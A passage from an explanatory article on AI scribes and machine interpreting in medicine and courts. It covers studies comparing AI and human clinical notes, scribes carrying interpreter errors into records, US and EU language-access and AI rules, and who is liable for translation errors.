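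Real systems are less consistent, because the wording and sound vary. Using several products may not help much, since different systems can share a mistake. But once someone finds a repeated fault, the developer can fix it for everyone, whereas no single fix would correct the 20,000 scattered human errors. To benefit from this, hospitals need to check samples of real conversations, report what they find, and repeat the checks after updates, which can introduce new faults.

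### Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers

For clinical notes, the alternative is usually the clinician's own writing. The US Veterans Health Administration compared AI-written and human-written notes in a study published in April 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes from recordings of five standard primary care cases. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written the notes, scored them out of 50 on ten measures, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness.

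Human notes scored higher on average in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3. Across all cases, AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, by slightly more than one point out of five on each.

The recordings included accents, background noise and a clinician speaking through a mask. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider with noise and masks. The researchers' contracts barred them from interpreting results for particular vendors, so a clinic can't use the study to pick the best product.

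This is strong evidence against filing AI drafts unread, but weaker evidence against using scribes at all. The human note-takers weren't working in a real clinic, where a doctor has to write while looking after the patient, often with another one waiting. The study also didn't test AI notes corrected by a clinician, which is how the products are meant to work. Its scores measure overall quality, so they don't show how many false statements either group made. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 test with simulated consultations in which an AI tool improved quality scores and shortened the appointments.

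Some consultations have both a human interpreter and an AI scribe. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two scribes on five scenes that three medical students acted out in English and Spanish, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of the errors into their notes. They did so much more often when the interpreter had changed the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10) than the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10).

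One AI scribe also recorded a patient's wheezing, which his carer had mentioned in Spanish but the human interpreter had left out. A system that can follow both languages could therefore act as a check on the interpreter.

However, a correct note can hide an error in the conversation. In another scene, the clinician advised Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter said every four, but both scribes wrote six. A later doctor would see the correct interval in the record and have no reason to suspect that the patient had heard a different one.

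### Where the rules draw the line

US health rules treat speech and text differently. Under the language access regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations, covered healthcare providers must offer a qualified interpreter when interpreting is required. If they use machine translation for critical text, or where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the output.

Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the health department, HHS, has described machine translation as "text based". An app that listens and speaks doesn't fit neatly into that description, and a human can't review live speech before the patient hears it. The most natural reading is that a provider may use such an app but must still offer a qualified interpreter.

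In an emergency, the rules already allow an adult accompanying the patient to interpret temporarily if no qualified interpreter is immediately available, but a qualified one should later confirm or add to what was said. Hospitals could arrange the same check after using an app in an emergency. The interpreter would need a recording or would have to go over the important points with the patient again.

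These duties survived two changes in 2026. In June, HHS (2026) announced that a court had struck down parts of the same rules that concerned gender identity, but that the core protections remained. In July, HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for policies that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Private individuals could already sue only over intentional discrimination, while the government could also act on unintentional discrimination, according to the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025). The July change makes it harder to use Title VI against a hospital whose app works well in Spanish but badly in Swahili.

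Other federal agencies have withdrawn guidance without removing the underlying duty. Homeland Security dropped its 2011 guidance on serving people with limited English, but the statute hasn't changed, as Dynamic Language, which sells language services, points out in *DHS rescinded its Title VI language access guidance*. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections* reports that the Treasury withdrew its guidance too. Organisations that receive federal funding now have less official advice on what counts as adequate, just as AI gives them a cheaper option.

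Courts have long preferred qualified human interpreters. The US Court Interpreters Act of 1978 requires federal judges to use certified interpreters, when reasonably available, in cases the government brings. State courts set their own rules. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI to save money (Murphy, July 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*).

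The same service has been cautious with transcripts. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 errors in more than 30,000 words, which the service gave as a word error rate of 2.2%. Only judges and court staff will use the system, mainly to find passages in long recordings. The service says they shouldn't rely on its text without checking the original audio, so an error may send someone to the wrong part of a recording but shouldn't become part of the official account of what a witness said.

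The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, including some in courts, policing and migration. The list doesn't name interpreting, and the Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may be exempt. Whether the requirements apply to a particular interpreting system would depend on what officials use it for. Ireland's first national guidance on AI in health and social care, published in July 2026, warned that over-reliance could erode staff skills, according to The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026).

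In Great Britain, regulators' treatment of AI scribes depends on a clinician reviewing the notes. WHO limited AI interpreting to internal meetings. An embarrassing mistake does less harm there, but attendees can still make an important decision based on a wrong figure.

Professional positions mostly favour AI as an assistant. McCourt (2020), on a teaching site for British emergency doctors, describes tools that could help interpreters with terminology and notes instead of replacing them. Writers in *The Linguist* raise safety concerns about machine translation, but their readers' jobs are also at stake. That interest is a reason to check their evidence, as it is for companies selling AI. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Heidi is developing its translation tool with Monash Health, an Australian hospital network that is also helping to evaluate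 it.

### Who is answerable?

Feinberg and colleagues describe liability for automated translation errors as poorly defined, which leaves clinicians and healthcare organisations unsure who would be responsible. Briva-Iglesias warns that these systems can shift responsibility between clinicians, interpreters and health systems.

Under the US health rule, the provider must offer an interpreter, so a hospital that offered only an app would be in a weak position even if the developer had caused the error. A clinician who signs a faulty AI note has accepted it as their own, which makes it harder to blame the scribe. The developer may be the only one able to fix the fault, but its contract may limit what it has to pay. When police relied on bad translations in the two American traffic stops, the courts excluded the prosecution's evidence.

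Patients have a more basic problem, because they first have to prove that there was an error. In the steroid example, the doctor remembers saying "You can't stop these tablets", and an AI scribe working from the English might record that correctly. The patient remembers the Spanish for "You can stop." Both are telling the truth, but the written record would then support the doctor. To show what happened, the patient would need a recording of both languages, which the clinic may not have kept.
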